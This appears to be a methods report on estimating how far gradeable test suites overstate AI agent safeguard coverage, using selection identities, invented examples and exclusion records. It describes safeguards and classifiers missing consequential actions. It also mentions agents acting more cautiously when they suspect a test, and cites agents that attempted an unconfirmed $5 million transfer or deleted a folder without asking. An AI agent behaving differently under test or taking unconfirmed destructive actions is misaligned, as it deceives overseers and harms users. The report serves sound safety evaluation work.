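# Estimating how far automatically gradeable test tasks overstate the coverage of AI agent safeguards

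## Safeguard coverage and why gradeable tasks can overstate it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by operating other software. It does this through tool calls, which are requests for actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The program around the model performs each action and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may stop and check with the user whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

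Most tool calls do no lasting damage when they go wrong. An agent that opens the wrong file can open another one. A consequential action is one that is hard or impossible to undo, such as wiping a database that has no backup or paying a fraudulent invoice. Such actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Claude, the company's own model, classified 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

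*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. A full record of that state must exist, whoever is acting must already have the power to write it back without someone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A delivered email fails the last condition even if the stored copy is deleted.

A safeguard is anything that blocks, questions or limits an agent's action, or makes it reversible. One kind is a permission rule, such as letting an agent read a calendar freely but requiring the user's approval before it sends an invitation. Another is a classifier, a model that judges proposed actions in place of a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now uses a classifier by default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes this classifier as targeting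 actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

Knowing that a safeguard exists reveals little about how often it works. Safeguard coverage is the share of consequential actions on which the safeguard acts as intended, and the miss rate is the remainder. Developers usually measure coverage on a test suite, a fixed set of tasks that they run before or outside real use, but users give agents whatever work they have.

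### How a program marks a task

Developers prefer to grade test suites with a program because a suite may hold hundreds of tasks and they rerun it for every new model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls such a program a grader and distinguishes the agent's account of its work from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks the database for the reservation instead of relying on that report. A task is gradeable when a program can check the outcome reliably without human judgment.

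*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 690 office tasks, using five small databases that stand in for a calendar, a mailbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. Every task starts from the same known contents. For each task, a short function computes what the databases should contain if the agent does the job correctly. When the agent has finished, a program compares all five databases with that expected state. If the task is to cancel the next meeting with Carlos, the expected state is the old calendar minus one event. An agent that removes a different meeting fails, and so does one that removes the right meeting but also sends an unwanted email. The program checks only the final state, so an agent that makes a mistake and repairs it still passes.

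Checks on a file system work the same way. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) adds conditions that a program can verify to existing desktop tasks, such as that certain files still exist with unchanged contents or that folder permissions are the same as before. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. *OSGuard* adds other entries to the browser history, and the grader fails any run in which those entries have disappeared.

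This grading method depends on each task having only one correct final database. For *τ-bench*, a suite of customer-service tasks, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote an instruction for a simulated customer, ran an agent on it, read the record and reworded the instruction until only one final database was possible. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. Even so, they note that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses the same method under the name final-state evaluation, acknowledges that a single check on the end state overlooks the quality of the interaction. The evaluator in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) still compares the final database with a correct one produced by replay,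 and adds checks written in ordinary language for only seven tasks.

### A deleted row and a promised price

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a duplicate order from a test database. The grading program needs an answer key that identifies the row to delete. The agent passes if that row is gone and every other row is intact. If the agent tries to delete a different row and a safeguard stops it, the program can record that too, because any deletion not in the answer key is wrong.

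Suppose a customer writes to ask whether last year's price still holds for a larger order, and the user tells the agent to deal with it. The agent replies that the price holds. A program can check that the message was sent, that the address was right and that the text contains a number, but not whether the company has just made a costly promise. That depends on who was entitled to grant the discount, what the sales team had already said by telephone, whether costs have risen since, and how the customer will read the reply. Two experienced managers might disagree. The grader has no expected mailbox state to compare with the real one, and a wrong answer does harm as soon as the customer relies on it.

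Test suites do contain emails, but often in a form that removes this difficulty. One *WorkBench* task has the agent check website traffic and, if traffic has held up, send a colleague the message "Site traffic was stable the past week, nice work." Because the task dictates the wording, the grader can match the email against it, but the agent has no opportunity to promise anything.

A more ambitious design grades each step as well as the final state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails in the mailbox fit that description. An agent that picks one and sends it may pass a check on the final state, but the grader counts a violation because the agent didn't know which email the user meant. Across 11 models,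 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. The figure falls to 4.1% when deliberately ambiguous requests like this one are excluded. Programs can therefore grade a good deal of office work if somebody lists the permissions beforehand. However, the paper stresses that this grading checks for authorisation, not harm. A requested reply to the right customer would pass whatever price it quoted.

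### Why coverage may look better in tests

Designers choose tasks partly because they are easy to mark. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) lists "verifiable" and "well-specified" among the qualities of a good task, and *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found that suites favour fields of work with "easily verifiable rewards". Anthropic's developer documentation advises test writers to mirror the real distribution of tasks and to automate marking where possible. These recommendations conflict when real tasks, like the price email, are hard to mark automatically.

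Testing only gradeable tasks distorts a coverage figure only if safeguards catch a different share of consequential actions in ungradeable work. The figure may be too high because whatever makes a task easy to grade may also make its consequential actions easier for safeguards to catch.

Explicit instructions are the best-documented reason gradeable tasks can overstate safeguard coverage. A task with one correct outcome usually needs a request that spells out what the agent may touch, and that clarity also helps a safeguard that reads the request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment using actions that three programming agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) proposed on maintenance tasks such as deleting old experiment files. The researchers submitted the same actions to each product's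 permission checker twice, changing only the wording of the request. The second version added a statement of scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to a named owner and project. The checkers wrongly approved between 67% and 92% of the out-of-scope actions under the original requests, and between 8% and 26% with the added statement. The researchers derived those statements from the answer key that defined which actions were out of scope, so even careful users would probably see a smaller improvement in practice.

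When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A suite of well-specified tasks may therefore give a safeguard very few out-of-scope actions to catch, and the safeguard's coverage figure would be based on only a few cases.

Resettable environments can also overstate coverage, because whatever a suite can reset is reversible within the suite. Anthropic's testing guide recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, which is sound practice because files left over from one trial can help or hinder the next. But this setup favors safeguards that rely on undoing changes, such as one that saves a copy before each change. Waghmare and Sufi simulated such a safeguard on recorded test runs, where 15 of 59 additions to files met their conditions for a private copy, and all 15 files were restored exactly. Outside the suite,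 a saved copy can't recall a message that a customer has read. The sandbox inflates a classifier's coverage less, since the command to delete a table looks much the same there as on a live system.

A grader can only flag dangers that its author listed in advance, and safeguards often start from similar lists. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes a classifier with more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data to outsiders. None of the groups into which Anthropic sorts these rules concerns promises to customers. If test authors and safeguard authors think of the same dangers, the test suite will mostly contain dangers for which a rule exists. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificially generated attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 overeager actions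 from real sessions. However, shared lists may not explain the gap, because the two sets differ in the type of danger as well as in their source, and 52 is a small sample.

### Why coverage may look worse

Some test suites are designed to tempt agents into unsafe actions. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan modified desktops so that the unsafe shortcut would look plausible and often take less effort than the safe route. They also tested guardrail models, which label a proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe before the agent performs it. The strongest overall, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly labelled 84% of the actions it had itself proposed earlier under instructions to be subtly unsafe, but only 50% of the actions from the modified desktops. These figures measure correct labels rather than coverage, but they show how much the choice of tasks can change a result when the safeguard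 stays the same. If ordinary users seldom encounter such tempting shortcuts, a suite made up of them will make the safeguard look worse than it is in real use.

The maintenance tasks that Yang and colleagues used raise a similar doubt. In the original runs, Claude Code's checker let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the study's 143 out-of-scope actions across three products broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. A person reviewing the same material might have approved many of them too. In an ordinary session, the user may have said earlier who owns which files, which would give the checker more information. The tasks also show that a task can be gradeable even if its request leaves out a rule in the answer key.

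Some work that no program can grade is easy for a safeguard to cover. A rule that requires approval before any outgoing message will stop the price email every time, even though it doesn't check prices, but it does nothing about the wrong row in the database. If a company relies on this rule, a test suite full of deletions would understate how well the rule covers the company's correspondence. Inflation, meaning coverage on the suite minus coverage in real use, can therefore be negative, and its sign has to be estimated for each safeguard and body of work.

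### Wrong mix, wrong grade, changed behaviour

A test suite can have the wrong mix of tasks even if every task is graded correctly. For example, it might contain a hundred database deletions and no price negotiations, while the product's users do plenty of both. A coverage figure that is accurate for that suite would then be wrong for the product.

A grader can also give the wrong result on a task that the suite does contain. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on *CORE-Bench*, a suite of scientific computing tasks, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. After researchers fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive program, it scored 95%. For safeguards, the more serious mistake is when a grader passes a run that should fail. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent that attempted an implausible transfer of $5 million without asking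 for confirmation. The transfer failed only because the account held too little money, so a check of the final balance would not detect the attempt.

A third possibility is that an agent recognises a test and acts more cautiously than it would at work. Even a perfect copy of a real task, correctly marked, would then give a misleading result. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) did not tell its programming agents that they were in a study. That helps, but an agent may still infer that it is being tested from artificial file names or an oddly tidy project.

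A test suite can have all three faults at once, and their effects can cancel out. For example, missing email tasks may make a safeguard look better than it is, while a faulty grader makes it look worse. The faults need different fixes, because a better grader doesn't supply the missing tasks, and adding those tasks doesn't stop an agent from noticing that it is being tested. Estimating inflation means correcting the mix of tasks, and bad grades and test-aware behaviour are errors in the data that the estimate uses.

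## Defining the population, the unit and the inflation to be estimated

To estimate inflation, a developer needs two coverage figures, one for the test suite and one for real use. The first comes directly from test results, but the second is undefined until someone specifies which product, months and actions it describes. Statisticians call such a target quantity an estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article for social scientists, asks researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says they should do this before collecting data and should identify the population and the outcome. A developer who chooses the definition after collecting the data can pick the one that makes the safeguard look best.

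### Product and period

The target population is the set of real actions that the estimate should describe. In its research on programming with agents, for example, Anthropic studied a population of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The product matters because people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, whereas thousands of customers run agents they designed themselves on the company's public API. The period matters because the users change. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a sample from early January would leave out about half of the people using the product six weeks later.

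The definition should also specify whether to count sessions in which users have switched the safeguard off. Newer users let Claude Code run without approval prompts in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% among people with 750 sessions of experience. The prompt covers none of the consequential actions in those sessions, so including them measures the protection users actually have, while excluding them measures how well the prompt works when it is on. Developers normally test a safeguard with it switched on, so including the switched-off sessions in a comparison with test results would wrongly attribute the effect of users' settings to the choice of test tasks.

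The population should include the actions that the safeguard blocked, so the count has to start from what the agent proposed. A log of completed actions contains every miss but omits the blocked actions. Test traffic should be excluded, though this can be hard to do. Anthropic could not separate its API customers' real actions from their evaluations, and suspected that several of the riskiest groups of actions were security tests.

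### Tool calls, sessions and users

Suppose that ten people use an agent for programming and ten use it for correspondence, with one session each. A programming session takes 100 tool calls, because the agent repeatedly edits files and runs tests, while a correspondence session takes 10. Programming then makes up half of the sessions but 1,000 of the 1,100 tool calls, so a random sample of tool calls would be about 91% programming. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its API sample, which gives more weight to long software workflows than to deployments that finish in a few actions.

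The coverage figure also depends on the unit. Suppose there are ten programming sessions with four consequential actions each, and ten correspondence sessions with one each. If the safeguard has a 90% chance of catching each action in the programming sessions and a 60% chance in the correspondence sessions, it catches 42 of the 50 actions on average, which is 84%. If every session counts equally, average coverage is 75%. If there are eight misses, each in a different session, 40% of sessions contain a miss. An engineer working on the safeguard would probably want the 84%, while a user about to start a session has more reason to care about the 40%.

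The choice of unit can change a rate severalfold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in an estimated 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages.

Session length may also affect the safeguard itself. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes ChatGPT's safeguards as more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. If agent safeguards weaken the same way, long sessions will contain both more consequential actions and a higher share of misses. Counting by action would then give lower coverage than counting by session, the reverse of the example above.

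The consequential action is the most convenient unit for estimating inflation. A safeguard acts on one action at a time, and a developer can count actions both in the test suite and in real use. The available data also support this unit best, because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. Estimating a rate per session also requires knowing how many consequential actions a session contains and how the misses cluster.

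### What counts as consequential

Developers draw this line in different places. *POLAR* (2026) presents a gate that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The gate uses a handwritten catalogue of how, if at all, each tool's effects can be reversed, and blocks calls whose effects can't be acceptably reversed. Such a catalogue is easy to apply to both test runs and real logs, but it can be crude, since an email tool has no inverse whether the message is a lunch invitation or a promise about price.

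OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) uses a broader category: actions that "affect the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before finalising them. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for the GPT-6 Astra model lists excessive access and circumvention of controls among potentially destructive actions, along with data loss and unauthorised transactions. An administrator might be able to revoke excessive access within minutes, so this list isn't limited to irreversible actions either.

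Any reasonable definition of which actions count will do, provided that it is the same for the test suite and for real actions. If the suite's count includes only deletions and payments while the count of real actions includes every email, the difference between the two coverage figures will partly reflect the difference in definitions.

The definition must also say whether coverage refers to the whole product or to one component. In Cursor's programming tool, only a small share of agent actions reach the review classifier, because lists of pre-approved commands and a sandbox handle many of the others. If a pre-approved script wipes a database, the classifier never receives the command, so its coverage figure is unaffected, but the product has failed to protect the user.

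"Acts as intended" needs a precise definition for each safeguard. An approval prompt should appear before every consequential action, whereas a classifier that blocks actions should stop only those the user hasn't authorised. If users authorised 95 of 100 consequential actions, a classifier that allows everything makes the correct decision 95 times, so counting every correct decision would give it 95% coverage. For a safeguard that blocks actions, the denominator should therefore contain only the actions it should stop.

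### Whether severe actions weigh more

In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the relevant actions. Among critical actions, it asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI notes that the 91.0% is an underestimate because of flaws in the evaluation. The apparent miss rate is 9% if all relevant actions count, but close to zero if only the critical ones do.

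One option is to grade severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale for agents under attack. The lowest two levels cover runs with no harmful effect and attempts that a control blocked. The next four cover, in ascending order, reversible actions that affect only the current user, irreversible ones that do the same, actions that reach another party or shared state, and actions that expand someone's privileges. The top level is for a chain of harmful actions that grow more severe. The scale ranks a calendar invitation to an outsider, even one the user can cancel, above the permanent deletion of the user's own file, though others might reasonably reverse that order.

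Such a scale ranks outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another, so weighted coverage also needs numerical weights. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a controller that decides whether an agent should act at once or first check, ask or stop, rates the consequence of a wrong action from 0 to 1. Suppose a safeguard faces 90 minor actions with a weight of 0.1 and 10 severe ones with a weight of 1, and catches 81 of the minor actions but only 5 of the severe ones. Its plain coverage is 86%, and its weighted coverage is 13.1 out of 19, or 69%. Reducing the weight of a severe action to 0.5 raises weighted coverage to 76%.

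Because the result is so sensitive to the weights, it seems better to report unweighted coverage for all consequential actions and a separate figure for the severe ones. OpenAI uses a similar severity threshold in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The card compares how many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour two models received in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. But severe actions are rare, so their coverage figure will usually come from a small sample.

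### The selection identity

Survey researchers have long dealt with coverage error, which arises when a list leaves some people out. *Methodological Background* (2013) quotes a definition from the statistician Robert Groves, who says that a survey can never measure people missing from its list, whether it samples the list or interviews everyone on it. Similarly, a developer who runs every task in a test suite a hundred times still learns nothing about tasks the suite omits, such as the price email.

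The size of the resulting error follows from a short calculation. Let g be the share of real consequential actions that arise in gradeable tasks. Let c₁ be the safeguard's coverage of those actions and c₀ its coverage of all the others. True coverage is the weighted average of the two:

true coverage = g·c₁ + (1 − g)·c₀

A test that measures gradeable work perfectly, and measures nothing else, gives c₁. Subtracting true coverage from that leaves:

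c₁ − g·c₁ − (1 − g)·c₀ = (1 − g)(c₁ − c₀)

The error is the share of consequential actions that the test omits, multiplied by the amount by which coverage of tested work exceeds coverage of omitted work. It is zero if the test omits nothing or if coverage is the same for both, and negative if the safeguard covers the omitted work better.

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive the same formula for people who don't answer a survey. In their example, respondents spend an average of $201 a quarter on clothing. The survey's average is $1.35 too low if 5% of people don't answer and they spend an average of $228, and $120 too low if 40% don't answer and they spend an average of $501.

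*Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing* (Eckman and Kreuter, 2013) illustrates the formula with data on American households. Field staff made a second list of the homes in areas that a national fertility survey had already visited, and missed 13.6% of the homes on the original list. Relying on the new list would have overstated the share of respondents in the two lowest income categories by about 12% in relative terms, but average age by only 0.3%. The errors differed because people in the missed homes differed from the other respondents far more in income than in age. Similarly, a single test suite could greatly inflate the coverage estimate for one safeguard and barely change it for another.

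The quantity g is the share of consequential actions that occur in gradeable tasks, which is easy to confuse with the share of tasks that are gradeable. Suppose that 60 of every 100 tasks are gradeable and contain one consequential action each, while the other 40 contain three each. Gradeable tasks are then 60% of all tasks but contain only 60 of the 180 consequential actions, so g is one third.

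In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a more general identity that applies to any way of selecting a sample. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains, the error in a sample average is the product of three quantities: the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample, the square root of (N − n)/n for a sample of n from a population of N, and the standard deviation of the outcome. If the sample consists of every gradeable action, the product reduces to (1 − g)(c₁ − c₀). The paper also notes that nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because the sample contains no excluded cases. For the same reason, a developer can't work out a suite's inflation from the suite's own results, however many there are.

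### An invented example

A hypothetical company has an agent that does both software and office work. The agent's safeguard is supposed to pause before every consequential action and ask the user for approval. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of work | Share of real consequential actions | Coverage | Share of consequential actions in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradeable software | 35% | 0.95 | 80% |
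| Ungradeable software | 15% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Gradeable office work | 15% | 0.85 | 20% |
| Ungradeable office work | 35% | 0.65 | 0% |

The suite contains only gradeable work, most of it software. It reports coverage of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.93, or 93%. True coverage uses the real shares:

0.35 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.8075

The safeguard therefore covers 80.75% of real consequential actions, and the inflation is 12.25 percentage points.

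A small part of this comes from the suite's mix of gradeable tasks. Software makes up 70% of the consequential actions in gradeable work in real use (35 out of 50), compared with 80% in the suite. With the real mix, coverage of gradeable work would be 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.92. The suite's extra software tasks therefore add 1 point.

The other 11.25 points come from leaving out ungradeable work. Half of the real consequential actions arise in gradeable tasks, so g is 0.5. Coverage is 0.92 in gradeable work and 0.695 in ungradeable work, so the identity gives 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.695) = 0.1125. A developer who perfectly balanced gradeable software tasks against gradeable office tasks would remove less than a tenth of the inflation.

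The split assumes that the safeguard performs the same on gradeable test tasks as on gradeable real ones. If a faulty grader or an agent that suspects it is being tested changes the results, inflation has a third component: measured coverage minus real coverage for the same kind of gradeable work. The example sets this component to zero and ignores sampling error. In practice, the company would know only the 93% and the composition of its suite. It would have to estimate the other figures by measuring real use, reweighting its test results and grading a sample of the omitted work.

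### From missed actions to harm

When coverage falls from 93% to 80.75%, the miss rate rises from 7% to 19.25%, so 2.75 times as many consequential actions go ahead without the safeguard. Suppose that 0.6% of the agent's tool calls are consequential, a little below the 0.8% that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's API sample. Every 10,000 calls then contain 60 consequential actions. Based on the suite's figure, 4.2 of them would go ahead without the safeguard, but the true number is about 11.6. If an average session takes 50 calls, that is one uncovered action in about every 17 sessions, where the company would have expected one in about 48.

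An uncovered action is one that the safeguard should have questioned and didn't. It does harm only if it was also wrong and nothing else prevented the damage. Most emails that an agent sends without asking may be exactly what the user wanted. Luck can also prevent the damage, as when a lack of funds stopped the $5 million transfer in *AgentAbstain*. In another *AgentAbstain* case, the instruction was to archive a single file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this without asking, and deleted the archive it had just made. The missing confirmation did harm only if the instruction was a mistake, in which case the user lost everything in the folder.

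*CASEL* expresses the same distinction as a product. The expected loss from an action is the probability that the action is wrong multiplied by the consequence if it is. The expected loss over many actions is the sum of these products, even when the errors are related. In the paper, the probability of error also depends on which check the controller chooses, so a check may reduce the risk without removing it. For example, a user in a hurry may approve a bad email when prompted, and the email then causes harm despite full coverage. Conversely, an error that no safeguard covers may still be caught before it causes harm, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe.

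The harm rate therefore need not rise by the same factor as the miss rate. In the invented example, about 2.4 of the 11.6 uncovered actions per 10,000 calls arise in gradeable work and about 9.2 in ungradeable work. Suppose that 2% of uncovered actions do harm in gradeable work and 6% in ungradeable work, where mistakes may be harder to notice. The product then causes about 0.6 harms per 10,000 calls. A company that applied the 2% to the suite's 4.2 uncovered actions would expect about 0.08 harms, a seventh of the true rate. If instead 4% did harm in gradeable work and 1% in ungradeable work, the true rate would be only about 1.1 times the company's estimate.

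## Recording which tasks the test suite left out and why

To use the selection identity, a developer needs to know how much work the suite omits and how well the safeguard covers that work. The developer can often learn the first from the suite's history, because whoever built the suite started with a pool of candidate tasks and discarded some of them. An exclusion record lists the tasks discarded at each step and why.

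### Following a pool through its filters

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) documents such a selection in detail. To test programming agents on short, casual requests like those that real users type, the researchers rewrote tasks from two existing suites, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. These supplied 1,231 problems from open-source software projects. The researchers excluded two that were neither bug fixes nor requests for new features, and required the remaining descriptions to contain certain kinds of information. For a bug fix, these included the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the fault and the computing environment. Only 302 of the 1,229 descriptions had everything. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment, which the researchers could look up and add. A quality check removed 22 of these 403 tasks, leaving 381.

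One of the two source suites, SWE-bench Verified, is itself a selection from the original SWE-bench. To build it, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and rejected those with vague descriptions or badly scoped tests, which left 500. The original SWE-bench already included only problems with tests that a program can run. An exclusion record that starts at the 1,231 tasks would omit both steps.

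*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) accounts for every task in a suite of 99, which tests agents that write and reuse their own tools. A program can grade 51 tasks. Another 24 are warm-up tasks that the researchers never meant to grade, 11 belong to a session whose checkers are unfinished, and 13 should have a checker but don't. Each run's record has a field showing whether the task has a checker, and the researchers report unchecked tasks separately instead of counting them as successes.

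Eleven of the 13 gaps are among the 24 tasks that involve malformed inputs, edge cases or chains of several tools, and only two are among the other 40. A total of 51 out of 64 would not show this, so a record should break its counts down by kind of task.

### Rejected, rewritten or never sampled

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 long tasks on a desktop computer. A second annotator checked each draft task for feasibility, ambiguity and overlap with other tasks, and the team revised or discarded any that failed. Two people then completed each task, several agents attempted it, and the team removed any task that was still infeasible or ambiguous. If a task allowed an unlimited range of valid results, the team tightened the instruction or dropped it.

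A count of removed tasks doesn't include this tightening, because the task stays in the suite with a request that now spells out something the user had left open. Yao and colleagues reworded their *τ-bench* tasks for the same reason. Yang and colleagues' experiment with added statements of scope showed that such changes can matter a great deal to a safeguard, so the record should keep the original wording next to the final one. It should also note changes of setting. *OSWORLD 2.0* replaces live email, banking and chat sites with self-hosted copies, which keeps tasks that would otherwise be impossible to repeat but also makes every payment and message in them reversible.

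The source of a task can affect whether it is included in a test suite. The *OSWORLD 2.0* team sent out questionnaires asking people to describe a task, supply the files and specify the result. The team kept few of these tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing context. About 90% of the final tasks came from the team's own trained annotators. If ordinary users' requests tend to be rejected for lack of context, a suite will leave out many of the vague requests that give a safeguard the least information.

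In *A Matter of TASTE*, a task is valid only if a program can verify success and the correct final state is reachable, so the price email could never become a candidate. The method starts from sequences of tool calls and has a language model invent a user and a situation to fit each one. It cuts a pool of 2,000 sequences to 50 or 114 for each field of customer service. Most of the discarded sequences have nothing wrong with them, because the method groups similar sequences and keeps one from each group. A record should therefore distinguish "not sampled" from "rejected".

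When a generated task fails its checks, the model tries again, and after repeated failures the method substitutes another sequence from the same group. The suite always ends up with 50 or 114 tasks, however many attempts failed, so the failures go unrecorded unless somebody logs them as they happen.

### A form for the record

The simplest form has one row for every candidate task, including those that made it into the suite. For the price email, the row might look like this:

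| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and kind of work | Request from a sales employee; office work |
| Original request | Deal with a customer's question about last year's price |
| Changes to wording or setting | None |
| Possible consequential actions | Sending a reply that commits the company to a price |
| Result (kept, rewritten, rejected, not sampled) | Rejected |
| First filter failed | No checker |
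| Other reasons | Ambiguous goal |
| Gradeability labels, before discussion | Ungradeable; ungradeable |
| Can a program tell whether the safeguard acted as intended? | Approval prompt: yes. Classifier: no |

The form includes every reason for excluding a task, because the first filter to catch a task with two faults removes it, and the second fault would otherwise go unrecorded. If the company later found a way to check replies about prices, this task would still be excluded because it is ambiguous.

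The last field may show that some omitted tasks are still usable. If somebody has marked sending the reply as consequential, a program can check whether an approval prompt appeared without having to judge the reply. The company could then use the task to measure the prompt's coverage even though it can't grade the agent's work. But testing a classifier that should stop only unauthorised promises requires judging the reply.

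The rows add up to a summary of each filter. Suppose the company in the invented example started with 600 real requests, half for software and half for office work, as in its real use. To keep the arithmetic simple, each task contains one consequential action.

| Reason for removal | Software tasks removed | Office tasks removed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original pool) | | | 600 |
| No checker | 50 | 130 | 420 |
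| Ambiguous goal | 25 | 50 | 345 |
| Annotators disagreed about the right outcome | 15 | 30 | 300 |
| Cannot be reset | 6 | 12 | 282 |
| Needs a live service | 12 | 30 | 240 |

The remaining 240 tasks consist of 192 software and 48 office tasks, which gives the suite its 80:20 mix. The first three filters removed the 300 tasks that no program could mark. These removals explain why g is 0.5, and they account for 11.25 of the 12.25 points of inflation. The last two filters removed 60 tasks that a program could have marked: 42 of the 90 gradeable office tasks but only 18 of the 210 gradeable software tasks. This shifted the mix from 70:30 to 80:20 and added the remaining point of inflation. The company could recover those 60 tasks, but not the other 300, by building a copy of the live service and a way to reset it.

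### Labelling a task's gradeability

As the last two filters show, a rejected task may still be gradeable, so the label needs a separate rule. In one workable rule, the labeller first lists the consequential actions the task could reasonably lead to. For each action, the labeller asks whether a program with an answer key could decide, from the recorded actions and the final state, whether the agent should have taken it. The task is gradeable if the answer is yes for every action, ungradeable if it is no for every action, and partly gradeable otherwise. A task that can't lead to a consequential action needs no label, because it doesn't affect coverage.

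An action isn't gradeable if a program can catch only some of its errors, such as a wrong address on the price email. A request to delete a duplicate order and explain the mistake to the customer is partly gradeable, because a program can grade the deletion but not the explanation. In the selection identity, the deletion counts as a gradeable action and the explanation as an ungradeable one.

Two people should label the tasks independently, without knowing which ones the suite kept. If the pool is large, they can label a random sample. Kim and colleagues had two annotators assess 100 items from each stage where a language model had processed the tasks, then settle their disagreements by discussion.

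The usual measure of agreement for two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers at the invented company each label the same 100 tasks. Each calls 50 gradeable and 50 ungradeable, and they agree on 86. Random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement on about 50, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

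Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had two language models judge whether agents had broken safety rules. On tasks in which an attacker had planted false information in the agent's surroundings, such as a shop listing, the judges disagreed 2% of the time and kappa was 0.898. On tasks with a tampered memory, they disagreed 3% of the time, yet kappa was higher, at 0.938. Violations were rarer in the tasks with planted information, so two judges who usually answered "safe" would have agreed often by chance, which kappa discounts. A developer whose task pool is almost entirely gradeable will see the same effect, and should report the plain rate of disagreement alongside kappa.

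The labellers' disagreements are also useful because they give a range for g, which would be lost if the record kept only the labels agreed after discussion. The invented company's labellers both called 43 tasks gradeable and disagreed on 14, so g could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57. If the two coverage figures stayed the same, omitted work would inflate coverage by 9.7 to 12.8 points.

### What the discarded tasks can reveal

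A developer who has kept the excluded tasks can compare them with the selected ones, as Kim and colleagues did for 381 selected and 848 excluded tasks. Given the original task descriptions, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the selected tasks and 63.0% of the excluded ones. The reference solutions changed an average of 134 lines of code in the selected tasks and 94 in the excluded ones.

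They also found that the selected tasks were spread more widely across software projects than the excluded ones. They measured this with the "effective number" of projects, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each project's share of the tasks. Four projects with a quarter of the tasks each give an effective number of four, and an uneven split among them gives a lower number. The effective number was 13.9 for the selected tasks and 11.0 for the excluded ones, largely because Django alone supplied 22.5% of the excluded tasks. The selection had therefore not favoured tasks that were easy, small or concentrated in a few projects.

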